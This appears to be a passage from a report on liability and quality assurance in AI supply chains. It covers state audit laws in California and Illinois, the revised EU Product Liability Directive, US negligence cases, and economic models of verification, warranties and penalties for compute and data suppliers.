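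SB 813 originally offered companies much more protection. At first, certification was an affirmative defence, so a developer could defeat a claim for injury or property damage by showing that an approved private body had certified the model at the time (CalMatters, *SB 813*, 2026). Legislators then weakened this to a rebuttable presumption, under which a court would presume that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise. The final text contains neither provision. It makes an audit that follows an identified standard "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a claim that AI caused harm, so a jury can consider a clean audit with the other evidence and still find that the developer was careless.

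If a careless certifier had approved a dangerous model, the liability shield's affirmative defence could have prevented an injured person from suing the developer, and the rule on auditors in *Bily* might have prevented the same person from suing the certifier.

California's other law, *AB 1405* (CalMatters, 2026), regulates auditors. It requires the state to open a public register by 1 January 2029, and from that date nobody may sell or conduct a "covered" audit without registering. To register, an auditor describes its services, standards and methods. The state doesn't test the auditor's competence, and it publishes the description with a statement that it isn't endorsing the auditor.

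Registered auditors can't audit controls they designed or operated. They also can't assign anyone to an audit who, as an employee of the audited company, had a significant role in the audited work in the previous 12 months. Their reports must describe gaps in the evidence, and they must keep their records for ten years. Earlier drafts would have stopped auditors from taking a job with the audited company for a year after the audit, but the final law only stops individuals from seeking or accepting one during the audit. Licensed accountants satisfy the independence rules if they follow their own profession's standards.

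AB 1405 could be less useful to buyers because its definition of a covered audit includes only audits of controls that a company needs to comply with state law. An auditor that checks a data vendor against ISO 42001 only because a customer asked may not need to register.

Of the three state laws, only Illinois' SB 315 requires developers to commission an audit. The requirement covers developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ calculations. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a significant step beyond California's and New York's existing safety laws. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that advocates also pushed for audits in those two states, but legislators dropped them.

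The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience working with experts on the safety of these models, but no state body approves the auditor. The developer must give the auditor access to everything reasonably necessary, but can require the auditor to read documents on the developer's premises and take no copies. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the similar laws in California, New York and Illinois have in practice created a national standard, because leading developers operate in all three states.

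| | California SB 813 | California AB 1405 | Illinois SB 315 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Is an audit compulsory? | No | No | Yes, for large frontier developers |
| Who approves auditors? | The state | Nobody, but they must register | Nobody |
| Main deadline | Criteria by 1 January 2028 | Registration from 1 January 2029 | Audits from 1 January 2028 |
| Penalty | Loss of the auditor's designation | Removal from the register and referral to enforcers | Up to $1 million, then $3 million, for the developer |
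| Legal benefit of a clean audit | Relevant evidence in a lawsuit | None | None |

For a developer that earns $500 million a year, the maximum penalty for a first violation in Illinois is 0.2% of its revenue. Only the attorney general can seek it, and the law sets no penalty for a careless auditor. The law gives private parties no new right to sue but preserves their existing rights. An injured person could use the auditor's published report as evidence in an ordinary negligence case. Because the auditor must describe any material failures to comply, the report might help that person more than the developer.

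A customer that relied on a careless Illinois audit when choosing a model would have trouble suing the auditor. The Illinois law deals with catastrophes, such as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. By the reasoning in *Caparo*, an audit under such a law isn't meant to guide purchases. Section 552 has a broader rule for information that someone has a public duty to provide, but it covers only the people and transactions the duty was meant to protect.

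### Do audit credits reward care or paperwork?

An insurer can give credit for an audit by charging the audited company less or covering it for more, or it can refuse to cover companies without an audit. If a developer pays $1 million a year for insurance, a 15% discount for being audited would more than cover the cost of a $100,000 audit. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which launched publicly in 2025, links insurance for AI agents to audits against its own standard, AIUC-1. In Britain, Cyber Essentials, a government-backed security certificate, comes with up to £25,000 of insurance for many organisations with a turnover below £20 million.

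An insurer has a better reason than most certifiers to care whether an audit is accurate, because it pays when the audited company has an accident. It can also try to cancel the policy of a customer who gave false answers. In 2022, Travelers asked a court in Illinois to cancel a cyber policy because the customer, International Control Services, had allegedly misstated how it used multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login. The customer agreed to the cancellation. But insurers set prices from past losses, and they have few of those for advanced AI, so they may at first have to reward whatever is easiest to document.

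Buyers can also give audited suppliers a preference in procurement, for example by treating their bids as if they were 5% lower. An audited bid of $10.3 million would then count as about $9.8 million and beat an unaudited bid of $10 million. The British government goes further and requires Cyber Essentials certification for some contracts that involve personal or sensitive information. A preference gives suppliers a reason to get audited before a customer asks, but a small data vendor may be unable to afford the fixed cost of an audit even if its data is excellent.

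A legal defence can be worth far more than a discount, since it might defeat a claim for hundreds of millions of dollars. A 2018 Ohio law gives companies a defence to some lawsuits over data breaches if their written security programme reasonably conforms to a recognised standard, such as the ISO 27000 family. The company must show that it created, maintained and complied with the programme. This design is sounder than SB 813's original defence, which depended on whether the model had a certificate.

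Supporters of audit credits argue that without them, careful companies bear a cost their competitors avoid. Customers who can't tell good safeguards from bad ones won't pay more for the good ones. An audit credit rewards careful companies and pays for evidence that customers and courts can use.

Critics reply that companies will do whatever earns the credit at the lowest cost. Mondaq's list of warning signs includes reports of "zero incidents" across dozens or hundreds of organisations. The auditor may also be reluctant to fail a company that pays it. Experiments in other industries have examined this problem.

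Which side is right depends largely on how often audits catch companies that have only the paperwork. Suppose real safeguards cost *c*, convincing paperwork costs *p*, and the credit is worth *V*. If an audit always passes real safeguards and catches paperwork alone with probability *d*, the company earns *V* − *c* from real safeguards and (1 − *d*)*V* − *p* from paperwork alone. It does better with real safeguards only if *dV* exceeds *c* − *p*.

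If real safeguards cost $600,000, faking the paperwork costs $100,000 and the credit is worth $1 million, the audit has to catch more than half of the companies that fake it to make real safeguards more profitable. If it catches only a fifth, the credit would have to exceed $2.5 million. The calculation leaves out the accidents that real safeguards prevent, which give a company another reason to install them. A full legal defence would remove much of that reason, because the company would no longer pay for many of the accidents it caused.

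## Are suppliers liable to injured third parties and regulators?

A liability cap normally binds only the companies that signed the contract. Someone injured by a developer's product never agreed to the cap, but also has no contract to sue under, so they usually have to claim under product liability or negligence law. Both kinds of claim are easier to bring against the company that made the finished product than against the companies that supplied its compute and data.

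### The EU's revised Product Liability Directive

The revised Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers liable for injuries caused by defective products even if they weren't careless. Each EU country must write it into national law. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) notes that the date was originally 9 December. Earlier products stay under the 1985 rules, but a substantial modification can bring them under the new ones. For example, a model released in November 2026 could come under the new rules after a large enough update.

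The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) treats software, including AI systems, as a product whether customers install it or use it online. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, damage to property that isn't used exclusively for work, and loss of data that isn't used for work, so a developer that loses $60 million because a faulty cluster ruined its training run can't recover that loss under the directive. Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, point out that the directive also doesn't cover discrimination and defamation, so people harmed in those ways must rely on other national law.

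The directive also covers components. Suppose a delivery robot hits a pedestrian because its vision model, bought from another company, didn't recognise her. If the model was defective and her loss is €500,000, she can claim the whole amount from either company. A €50,000 cap in the model's licence doesn't affect her claim, because Article 15 bars companies from using a contract to limit their liability to an injured person. The model's supplier can avoid liability by proving that the defect came from the robot's design or from the robot maker's instructions.

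If the robot maker had used free software that volunteers published outside any business, she could sue only the robot maker. The directive exempts the volunteers but not a company that builds their software into a commercial product.

Under Article 9, a claimant who presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. If the defendant doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. If technical complexity makes a defect or causal link excessively difficult to prove, the court must also presume it once the claimant shows that it is likely. She doesn't have to explain how the model works. The defendant can rebut either presumption.

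Nobody knows how generously courts will apply the rule on excessive difficulty. The law professor Christiane Wendehorst called the rule a "loose cannon" in an interview for *OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic could face civil liability in EU* (Bertuzzi, 2024).

### Are compute and data products?

The directive doesn't cover services as such, but it does cover a "related service", a digital service without which a product can't perform one of its functions. The service is covered only if the product's manufacturer supplied it or agreed to its integration. The recitals, which explain the directive's purpose, give live traffic data in a navigation system as an example and exclude internet access.

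| What the supplier provides | Is it likely to be covered? |
| --- | --- |
| GPUs rented to train a model | No, because the service helps make the product but isn't part of it |
| A finished model that customers use online | Yes, as software |
| Cloud computing that a robot needs in order to steer | Probably, as a related service |
| A live data feed that a product needs | Probably, as a related service |
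| A fixed collection of training data | Probably not |

A cloud company can fall outside the new EU Product Liability Directive when it rents out GPUs but within it when it sells access to a model. The European Law Institute's *Liability for Defective Software Under the New EU Product Liability Regime* identifies three routes to liability for a digital offering: it may be software, the supplier may use software to provide it, or it may be a service related to a software product. A cloud company that puts its own brand on another developer's model is also liable as a manufacturer. Latham & Watkins' *New EU Product Liability Directive Comes Into Force* (2024) calls such a company a "quasi-manufacturer".

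A cloud provider could still argue that offering a related service doesn't make it liable, because Article 8 imposes liability on the "manufacturer" of a defective component and the definitions list the provider of a related service separately. This argument would probably fail, since the recitals treat related services as components and aim to extend liability to them.

The case against covering a training dataset is stronger. According to the recitals, information isn't a product, and digital files are products only if they control manufacturing machines. An injured person could reply that a model's training data is a component, which Article 4 defines as "any item, whether tangible or intangible" that is integrated into a product. But the directive defines a manufacturer as someone who makes a product, and a company that sells only information doesn't make one. It is also debatable whether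 training integrates the data into the model or only uses the data to adjust it.

In *Krone* (2021), the EU's Court of Justice held that inaccurate health advice didn't make a printed newspaper a defective product under the old directive. An Austrian newspaper had advised readers to treat rheumatic pain by applying grated horseradish for two to five hours, when it should have said two to five minutes. A reader who followed the advice had a toxic skin reaction.

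AI developers might use *Krone* to argue that a chatbot's bad advice is only information. Bertuzzi notes that the case concerned a newspaper rather than a component of another product, and that a model could count as a related service. The new directive also expressly covers software. The argument should therefore be weaker for a chatbot than for a dataset seller, whose product is much closer to a newspaper.

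### Recourse between firms

A company that has compensated an injured person can seek a contribution from any other company that is also liable under the directive. National law determines how much it can recover. The ban on liability caps protects only the injured person, so a cap can still limit what one company recovers from another. If the robot maker pays the pedestrian €500,000 and the model's supplier was entirely at fault, the robot maker would still bear €450,000 under a valid €50,000 cap.

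The directive also lets a small software company agree with its customer that the customer won't seek any contribution from it. Bertuzzi suggests that large AI companies may ask their customers for the same waiver. A court might refuse to enforce a large company's waiver because the directive expressly allows it only for small companies, but the directive doesn't expressly prohibit one. A small business that builds an app on a large developer's model therefore risks paying for a defect it could neither find nor fix.

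### National rules and the withdrawn liability proposal

EU countries had until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. About four months earlier, Reed Smith counted three countries with finished laws (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), 12 with drafts, seven with first steps taken and five with no known public progress. Germany published its law on 27 October. Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that Ireland had not published a draft by 4 December, although the responsible department said it would meet the deadline.

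If a country is late in implementing the directive, an injured person generally can't enforce it directly against a company. Courts must interpret existing national law to match the directive as far as possible, and the person may have a claim against the state for the delay.

Even countries that implement the directive on time will have different rules. A manufacturer can normally avoid liability by proving that scientific knowledge at the time couldn't have revealed the defect, which might matter for new AI systems. Finland doesn't allow this defence, while Germany keeps it for most products. Finland and Sweden have also proposed making it easier for claimants to benefit from the presumptions, but Reed Smith questions whether the directive permits that.

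A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026) explains that German courts can order third parties, including suppliers, to disclose evidence under the new law. A dataset seller might have to produce its records of who wrote a disputed answer, even if it isn't liable for the injury. It can refuse to reveal trade secrets, and its failure to cooperate doesn't create a presumption that the developer's product was defective.

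In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive, which would have made fault-based claims easier to prove, partly by giving claimants access to documents about high-risk AI systems. IADC's *EU Updates on Liability for AI and Software* dates the announcement of its withdrawal to 11 February 2025. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues that the withdrawal left claimants' access to those documents unclear. The gap is larger for harms such as discrimination than for physical injuries, where the Product Liability Directive's own disclosure rules apply.

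Some lawmakers want to bring AI liability rules back. A Green member of the European Parliament compared AI to an exploding phone charger, which "we never call" innovative. But *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the parliament was split in October 2026.

According to Mondaq's *Italy's Evolving AI Framework*, an Italian decree in force since 30 September 2026 lets courts order a defendant or a third party to disclose evidence about an AI system. If someone breaches the EU's AI Act and damage follows, the court presumes that the breach caused the damage unless the defendant shows otherwise. A third party that ignores a disclosure order faces a penalty of €1,500 to €10,000, which may be too small to persuade a large supplier to reveal valuable records.

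Britain hasn't changed its law. The Law Commission, which advises the government on legal reform, proposed in October 2026 that strict product liability should cover software and AI, and expects to publish its final report in late 2027, according to The Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026).

### What EU law requires in supply contracts

Article 25(4) of the AI Act applies to providers of high-risk AI systems, such as tools for screening job applicants, and to the companies that supply their tools, services or components. The provider and supplier must agree in writing what information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply with the Act. For example, a provider that pays a company to label CVs must examine that training data for bias, so the agreement should give it the labelling instructions and enough information about the labellers to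 do so.

This gives the provider a legal reason to insist on records, and a supplier that then withholds them breaches the contract. It doesn't make the supplier promise that its labels are accurate. The AI Office can publish voluntary model terms, and the *ADAPT Centre Contribution on Implementation of the EU AI Act* (2025) recommends considering common-law versions for suppliers from North America.

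Suppliers that release tools or components to the public under a free and open-source licence don't need a written agreement, unless they supply a general-purpose AI model. So a provider that downloads an open-source labelling tool can't use Article 25(4) to make the tool's author answer questions.

The EU has delayed the rules for high-risk systems. Mondaq gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as the screening tool, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. Providers that sign a three-year data contract before these dates should write the required help into it, because they may have little leverage to add it later.

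Article 13 of the Data Act, another EU regulation, protects companies from unfair terms that another company imposes on them about data access, data use, and liability for breaching data obligations. A term counts as imposed if the other company supplied it and refused to change it despite an attempt to negotiate. The company that supplied the term has to prove that it wasn't imposed.

Some imposed terms are always unfair and therefore not binding. A data seller can't use them to exclude liability for intentional or grossly negligent acts, exclude all remedies for breach, or give itself the exclusive right to decide whether the data matches the contract. A term that "inappropriately" limits liability is presumed unfair, but the seller can try to justify it. If a seller rejected a developer's request to raise a €100,000 liability cap on a €2 million dataset, the developer could challenge the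 cap under Article 13, but not the price, which the article doesn't cover.

Article 13 has applied to new contracts since 12 September 2025. It will be less useful for compute contracts, because a clause about slow GPUs usually doesn't concern data access or data obligations.

### Negligence and proof in the United States

For more than a century, American courts have let injured people sue careless manufacturers they had no contract with. In *MacPherson v. Buick* (1916), a wheel made of defective wood collapsed and injured the car's owner, who had bought the car from a dealer. Another company had made the wheel, but New York's highest court held Buick liable because it could have found the defect by inspecting it. A developer that buys training data and doesn't check it could face a similar argument.

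A claim against the data supplier is harder. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people became seriously ill after using a mushroom encyclopaedia to choose what to eat. A federal appeals court held that the book's ideas weren't a product and that the publisher had no duty to check their accuracy. But in *Brocklesby v. United States* (1985), the same court had upheld a verdict against the publisher of an aviation chart after a crash in Alaska, even though the government had designed the faulty landing procedure the chart showed. The court explained in *Winter* that such charts are technical tools, more like a compass than a book about how to use one. A dataset of medical answers is like a book in that people wrote it as text, but like a chart in that the developer uses it as a tool, to build a model.

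In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued Google and the company behind the chatbot service Character.AI after her 14-year-old son's suicide. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let product-liability claims proceed, including a claim that Google was liable as the supplier of a component. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether either was liable.

The plaintiff also has to prove that the supplier's fault more likely than not caused the injury. Suppose a health chatbot gives dangerous advice in 2 of every 10,000 answers when trained without a supplier's data and in 3 when trained with it. The data accounts for only one in three dangerous answers, so these figures alone don't show that it probably caused a particular injury. If the rate with the data were 5 in 10,000, the data would account for three in five. Few injured people could afford to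 train models with and without the data to measure those rates.

Government lawsuits have focused on developers too. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026), California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging that it endangered the public by developing and testing powerful models without adequate safeguards. A win for California wouldn't by itself make the companies that rented GPUs to OpenAI liable.

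The AI LEAD Act, a federal bill that Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would treat AI systems as products and let injured people sue their developers in federal court. In early 2026, the bill was still before a Senate committee, and state law governed most of these claims.

### Duties to know customers and control exports

American export controls restrict the sale of advanced GPUs to China and some other destinations. A supplier that ships chips to a banned buyer may owe the government a large penalty, even if the chips work perfectly. Supplying GPUs that run 20% too slowly doesn't violate export law, though the supplier may owe its customer money.

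Customer checks serve the same national-security purpose. In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed requiring cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers and report some large training runs. It had not issued a final rule by early 2026. Such a rule would help the government identify who was renting GPUs, but it wouldn't help customers find out whether the GPUs worked.

Several bills would add to these duties. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require controlled chips to have location verification and exporters to report diverted chips. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House of Representatives passed in January 2026, would extend export controls to foreign customers that use chips through the cloud. Neither bill had become law by then.

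These duties can still affect payment. If the government orders a supplier to cut off a customer, the contract determines who bears the cost. Under its contract with CoreWeave, OpenAI usually wouldn't owe fees during such a suspension, but a customer without a similar clause might have to keep paying for machines it can't legally use.

### One injury from faulty training data

Suppose a developer in Berlin buys 20,000 medical answers from a supplier for €2 million and uses them to train a health app, which it releases in 2027. The supplier's doctors misplaced a decimal point in 40 of the answers, all about a children's medicine. A father follows the app's advice and gives his daughter ten times the correct dose, causing injuries that cost €3 million.

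The daughter's best claim is against the developer. The app is software, and she has suffered a physical injury. Her lawyers need to show what the app told her father, which could be difficult if he didn't save the answer and the developer has since updated the model. They can ask the court to order the developer to produce its logs. The developer might cite *Krone* and argue that it supplied only information, but a court could answer that the app itself was defective software.

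She would have much more trouble suing the data supplier. She may not know it exists, because companies in an AI supply chain often see little beyond their own contract partners. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) calls this limit the "accountability horizon". If the dataset isn't a product or component, she has to prove under ordinary German law that the supplier was careless and that its 40 wrong answers led to the app's advice. A court order might get her the supplier's editing records, but those wouldn't show what the model learned from the wrong answers.

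If the developer pays the €3 million, it will want to recover it from the supplier. The directive gives it a right of recourse only against companies that are liable under the directive, so it probably has to rely on its contract with the supplier. It must prove that the supplier broke a promise about accuracy and that this caused the injury. Hacker and Holweg recommend keeping an unmodified copy of the base model so that experts can test whether a harmful answer came from the base model or from later changes. If the developer kept a copy of its model from just before it added the medical answers, it could compare the two versions in the same way. It would also need to rule out other data from the same stage of training as the cause.

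A developer that proves its whole claim may still not recover its full loss. For example, a developer might lose €3 million under a contract that caps the supplier's liability at the €2 million fee. If the supplier has €300,000 in assets and €1 million of insurance, the developer recovers at most €1.3 million and bears the other €1.7 million. If the insurer refuses to pay, the developer recovers only €300,000.

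The supplier's insurer may refuse to pay for several reasons. Many professional liability policies cover only claims made while the policy is in force, and the supplier's may have lapsed by the time the developer claims. The policy may also exclude AI. Verisk, which writes standard policy terms for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. The developer's own insurer might cover the €3 million, but if it then pursued the supplier in the developer's place, it would face the same cap.

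An injured person's options can also depend on where the injury happens. Italy's decree lets a person harmed by an AI system request insurance details from the company allegedly responsible. The company must provide them within 30 days, and the person can then sue the insurer directly. The insurer pays no more than the policy limit and can raise defences that existed before the injury.

If the developer is bankrupt and uninsured, the daughter may recover nothing. The directive allows countries to create compensation funds for such cases but doesn't require them to. A&O Shearman reports that the German parliament has asked the government, in a non-binding resolution, to examine a privately financed fund.

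## How do payment rules change what suppliers choose to verify?

A supplier decides whether to prove its quality long before anyone sues. It compares the cost of proof with how much more buyers will pay for proven supply, and that premium depends partly on what other suppliers do.

In a large hypothetical market, a good dataset is worth $100,000 to any developer and a poor one is worth $60,000. Eighty percent of suppliers sell good data. Each supplier knows which kind it sells, but developers know only the proportions. If developers compete for the data and care only about its average value, an unverified dataset sells for 0.8 × $100,000 + 0.2 × $60,000 = $92,000. A supplier of good data gets $8,000 less than its data is worth, and a supplier of poor data gets $32,000 more.

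### How hidden quality drives out good supply

In *The Market for "Lemons"*, Akerlof (1970) explained how a shared price like this can destroy a market. The owner of a used car knows whether it is a "lemon" but the buyer doesn't, so good and bad cars sell for the same price. Owners of good cars may then decide not to sell.

The same could happen if good datasets are expensive to produce. Suppose 30 of the 80 good suppliers need at least 94 to cover their costs, and the other 50 need at least 90. At a price of 92, the 30 leave. The remaining data is worth about 89 on average, so the other 50 leave too, and developers can buy only poor data at 60.

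With many grades of quality, trade can stop completely. In Akerlof's example, cars' values to their owners range evenly from 0 to 2, and each car is worth 50% more to buyers. At a price of 1, only owners who value their cars below 1 will sell. Those cars are worth an average of 0.5 to their owners and 0.75 to buyers, who refuse to pay 1. The same thing happens at every other price, so no cars are sold.

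A shared price also discourages suppliers from improving their data. A supplier of poor data that spends 25 to make it good still sells it for about 92, because one supplier's improvement barely changes the market average.

### When does proof pay?

Now suppose only good suppliers can buy proof of their quality. If nobody else verifies, a good supplier can sell unverified data for 92, or pay *c* for proof and sell for 100. It verifies if *c* is less than 8, the difference between the two prices.

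If all the other good suppliers verify, developers assume that unverified data is poor and pay 60 for it. A good supplier then keeps verifying if 100 − *c* is more than 60, which means the cost of proof, *c*, must be less than 40.

Between 8 and 40, the market can therefore settle with either no suppliers verifying or all good suppliers verifying, because in both cases no supplier gains by changing its choice alone. A good supplier gains more from verifying when more of the others do, because each one that leaves the unverified pool lowers the pool's average quality.

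| Good suppliers that verify | Price of unverified data | Gain from verifying, before paying for proof |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 92 | 8 |
| 50% | 86.7 | 13.3 |
| 75% | 80 | 20 |
| 90% | 71.4 | 28.6 |
| All | 60 | 40 |

If proof costs 20, a good supplier does better to verify when more than 75% of good suppliers do, and better not to when fewer do.

Buyers can push the market past the tipping point with a temporary audit credit. The first good supplier will buy proof for 20 if the credit is slightly more than 12. When half of the good suppliers verify, a credit of about 7 is enough, and beyond 75% no credit is needed. If a developer instead announces that it will pay only 60 for unverified data while its competitors still pay 92, good suppliers will sell to the competitors.

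Verification can leave suppliers worse off without benefiting developers. If proof costs 20, a good supplier keeps 80 after paying for it, compared with 92 if nobody verifies. Poor suppliers get 60 instead of 92, and developers pay what the data is worth on average in both cases. Proof creates value only if it changes what suppliers offer. If it cost 5, good suppliers that need at least 94 would stay in the market, because they would keep 95 instead of 92. If it cost 10, a poor supplier would gain by spending 25 to improve its data, because it would keep 100 − 10 − 25 = 65 instead of 60.

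Lowering the cost of proof could therefore do more than tightening the payment rule. Ammann and Dalrymple propose a three-year programme, costing about $30 million, to develop verification hardware for AI chips. They argue that companies are unlikely to build it themselves because none has the right combination of skills, resources and incentives. If the programme brought the cost of proof below 8, the first supplier would no longer need a bonus to start.

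### When does silence count as bad news?

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) considers a seller that can prove its claims for free. In its example, a buyer sees a closed box that could hold up to 100 apples, and the seller knows the number but can't lie about it. If the seller says there are at least six apples, the buyer should assume exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said "at least seven". If the seller says nothing, the buyer should assume the box is empty.

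All but the worst sellers therefore want to disclose, even without competitors. Grossman notes that the economist Paul Milgrom developed a game-theoretic version of the same argument. The argument suggests that a developer should be suspicious of a compute supplier that can run a standard benchmark in an hour but won't show the results.

Buyers can infer much less from a seller's silence about quality when proof is expensive. In Grossman's analysis of costly disclosure, if proof costs more than the difference in value between the best and worst goods, sellers of both get the same price unless they can signal quality in another way. This matches the upper threshold in the dataset market.

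Buyers can also infer less from a supplier's silence if the supplier may not know the truth. A data broker, for example, may never have checked whether it holds the rights to a collection. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the rights are clean, a check costs 5, and the broker would have to disclose the result. After a check, the collection would sell for 100 if the rights were clean and 60 if they weren't, an average of 92, which leaves the broker 87 after the cost of the check. Without a check, it would earn 92. A warranty that covers only problems the broker knows about gives it even more reason not to check, whereas one without that limit gives it a reason to check, because it will have to pay for bad data whether or not it knew.

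### How a warranty can replace proof

A supplier that can't prove its quality may still be able to promise money if something goes wrong. This works when failure is easier to observe than quality. Grossman's examples include a lawyer who charges $10,000 if he wins a case but only $1,000 if he loses, instead of trying to prove how good he is.

Suppose a GPU cluster is worth 105 to a customer if it runs without a serious failure, and a failure costs the customer 100. A good cluster has a 5% chance of failing and a poor one has a 45% chance, so they are worth 100 and 60 on average. If the supplier promises to pay the full 100 after a failure, the customer can safely pay 105 for either cluster. After paying for failures, the supplier keeps an average of 100 from a good cluster and 60 from a poor one.

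Suppose the poor supplier offers to pay only 50 after a failure. A customer that believed the cluster was good would pay 102.5, and the supplier would expect to pay out 22.5 and keep 80. A good supplier would keep 100 under either warranty, but a poor one gains 20 by avoiding full cover, so the customer should suspect a supplier that offers less.

Grossman's model has one seller and customers who dislike risk. He explains that Michael Spence's earlier model, from 1977, has many sellers, and that the high-quality firms in it offer larger warranties. Spence's customers need to know how warranties and quality are related across the market, while Grossman's can work out from the seller's incentives why it is offering less than full cover.

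Real warranties don't follow this pattern neatly. *Efficient Remedies for Breach of Warranty* (Chapman and Meurer, 1989) points to evidence that warranties are similar within industries even though product quality varies.

Customers may also choose too little cover because they underestimate the risk. *Warranties* (Wehrt 1998), a survey of the economic literature, describes customers who think products fail a third as often as they do. Such a customer would think the poor cluster had a 15% chance of failing and would value full cover at 15, although it costs the supplier 45. The customer would probably choose no warranty. It might also choose the wrong cluster. Without a warranty, the good cluster would seem worth only about 13 more than the poor one, so the customer would refuse to pay 15 more for it, even though the true difference is 40.

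### When the buyer also affects the result

A warranty that covers every failure makes the supplier careful but can make the customer careless. A GPU cluster may fail because the supplier didn't maintain it or because the customer ignored its operating limits. Cooper and Ross (1985), in *Product Warranties and Double Moral Hazard*, modelled warranties for products whose performance depends on what both sides do. If neither side can observe how careful the other is, the contract can't simply require both to take care.

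Suppose again that a failure costs 100. Better maintenance costs the supplier 4 and lowers the chance of failure by ten percentage points. Staying within the operating limits costs the customer 3 and has the same effect. The supplier does the maintenance only if the warranty pays more than 40, because maintenance reduces its expected payout by a tenth of that amount. The customer bears whatever the warranty doesn't cover, so it stays within the limits only if the warranty pays less than 70. Both sides therefore take care if the warranty pays between 40 and 70.

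A partial warranty works less well if each side can choose exactly how much effort to make. Under a warranty that pays 50, the supplier stops spending once another dollar of maintenance saves it less than a dollar in warranty payments, even though that dollar would still prevent almost two dollars of total loss. The customer also stops too early, because it too bears only part of the loss. Wehrt explains that the supplier's incentives are right only with full cover and the customer's only with none, so a partial warranty is a compromise. A liability cap can therefore be reasonable even when the supplier isn't hiding a problem.

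The parties can write a better warranty if they can distinguish the causes of failure. Chapman and Meurer describe the law professor George Priest's example of refrigerator warranties that cover the motor but not the door, because motor failures are usually the manufacturer's fault and door failures the owner's. A compute contract could similarly cover GPU and network faults but exclude crashes caused by the customer's software.

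Warranty cover can also change over time. Cooper and Ross (1988), in *An Intertemporal Model of Warranties*, tried to explain why warranties usually shrink over time and expire long before the product wears out. They found that a two-period warranty can, under certain conditions, give both sides the right incentives. For example, a supplier of GPU servers might cover the full cost of failures in the first three months and half the cost of later ones.

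### How large must the penalty be?

If good suppliers in the dataset example sell for 100 with a warranty of quality, a poor supplier that makes the same promise gains 40, because it sells for 100 instead of 60. If the chance of detection is *d* and the penalty when caught is *P*, lying stops being profitable when *d* × *P* reaches 40. With a 10% chance of detection, the penalty must be at least 400.

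Ordinary damages are far too small to deter lying. If a supplier pays only for the 40 of missing value when it is caught, it pays 4 on average and still gains 36 by lying. The parties might write a penalty of 400 into the contract, but New York courts don't enforce an agreed payment that is simply a punishment.

A liability cap weakens the supplier's incentive to be honest. If the cap equals the price of 100, a 10% chance of detection costs the supplier only 10 on average. If lying gains the supplier 40, the cap deters it only when the chance of detection reaches 40%. A court may ignore the cap if the supplier lied deliberately, but the developer would have to prove intent as well as the defect. A supplier with only 100 in assets has the same incentives as one with a cap of 100, even if its contract sets a higher cap or none.

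The developer can improve detection instead. If five independent checks each have a 10% chance of finding the defect, there is a 41% chance that at least one will find it. Running the same check five times will probably help less, because it is likely to miss the same things each time.

Lost future business can add to the penalty. If a supplier would lose profits worth 300 from other customers after being caught, a cap of 100 is enough to bring its total loss to 400. Akerlof gives brand names as an example, because disappointed customers can refuse to buy from the brand again.

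Reputation keeps suppliers honest most effectively when faults appear quickly. Wehrt explains that suppliers need to earn a larger premium to stay honest if customers take longer to discover defects. A data supplier that sells pirated books could collect the full price for several years before a lawsuit damages its reputation, and a new company may have no reputation to lose.

### What if the certificate or the refusal is wrong?

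So far, only good suppliers could prove their quality. Suppose instead that an auditor wrongly passes a quarter of poor datasets. If certified data sells for 100 and uncertified data for 60, a poor supplier that applies for certification has a 25% chance of earning an extra 40, so it gains 10 on average.

With a fee of 5, all 20 suppliers with poor data apply and about five pass. The certified group contains 80 good datasets and five poor ones, so developers should pay about 97.6 per dataset. With a fee of 15, the suppliers with poor data wouldn't apply, and certified data would sell for 100. A higher fee can therefore make a certificate more reliable, as long as suppliers with good data can afford it. If the auditor passes everyone, certified data is worth 92, the same as unverified data, and the fee is wasted.

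Failing good suppliers by mistake causes a different problem. Suppose the auditor passes no poor datasets but wrongly fails 10% of good ones, and nobody else learns who failed. The eight good suppliers that fail sell their data alongside the 20 poor suppliers, which raises the price of unverified data from 60 to 71.4. The most a good supplier will pay for an audit then falls from 40 to about 26, because it may fail and can earn more without a certificate.

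Buyers can also refuse good supply by mistake. Suppose a developer's test detects 40% of poor supply but wrongly fails 10% of good supply, and a supplier that fails loses the whole price of 100. This might happen with GPU time, which can't be resold once the time has passed. The test deters sellers of poor supply, because they lose 40 on average. But a seller of good supply expects to receive only 90, so it would accept the test only if unverified supply sold for less than that.

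A retest solves most of this problem. If a good supplier can always show that a failure was a mistake by paying 5 for a better test, wrongful failures cost it only 0.5 on average.

### Rejecting supply because the market price fell

A buyer may also refuse supply for reasons unrelated to its quality. *Sales and Leases Outline*, a study guide, describes a buyer that rejects faulty goods after their market price has fallen $3,000 below the contract price. Even after spending $500 to store the goods for return, the buyer is $2,500 better off than if the seller had delivered sound goods.

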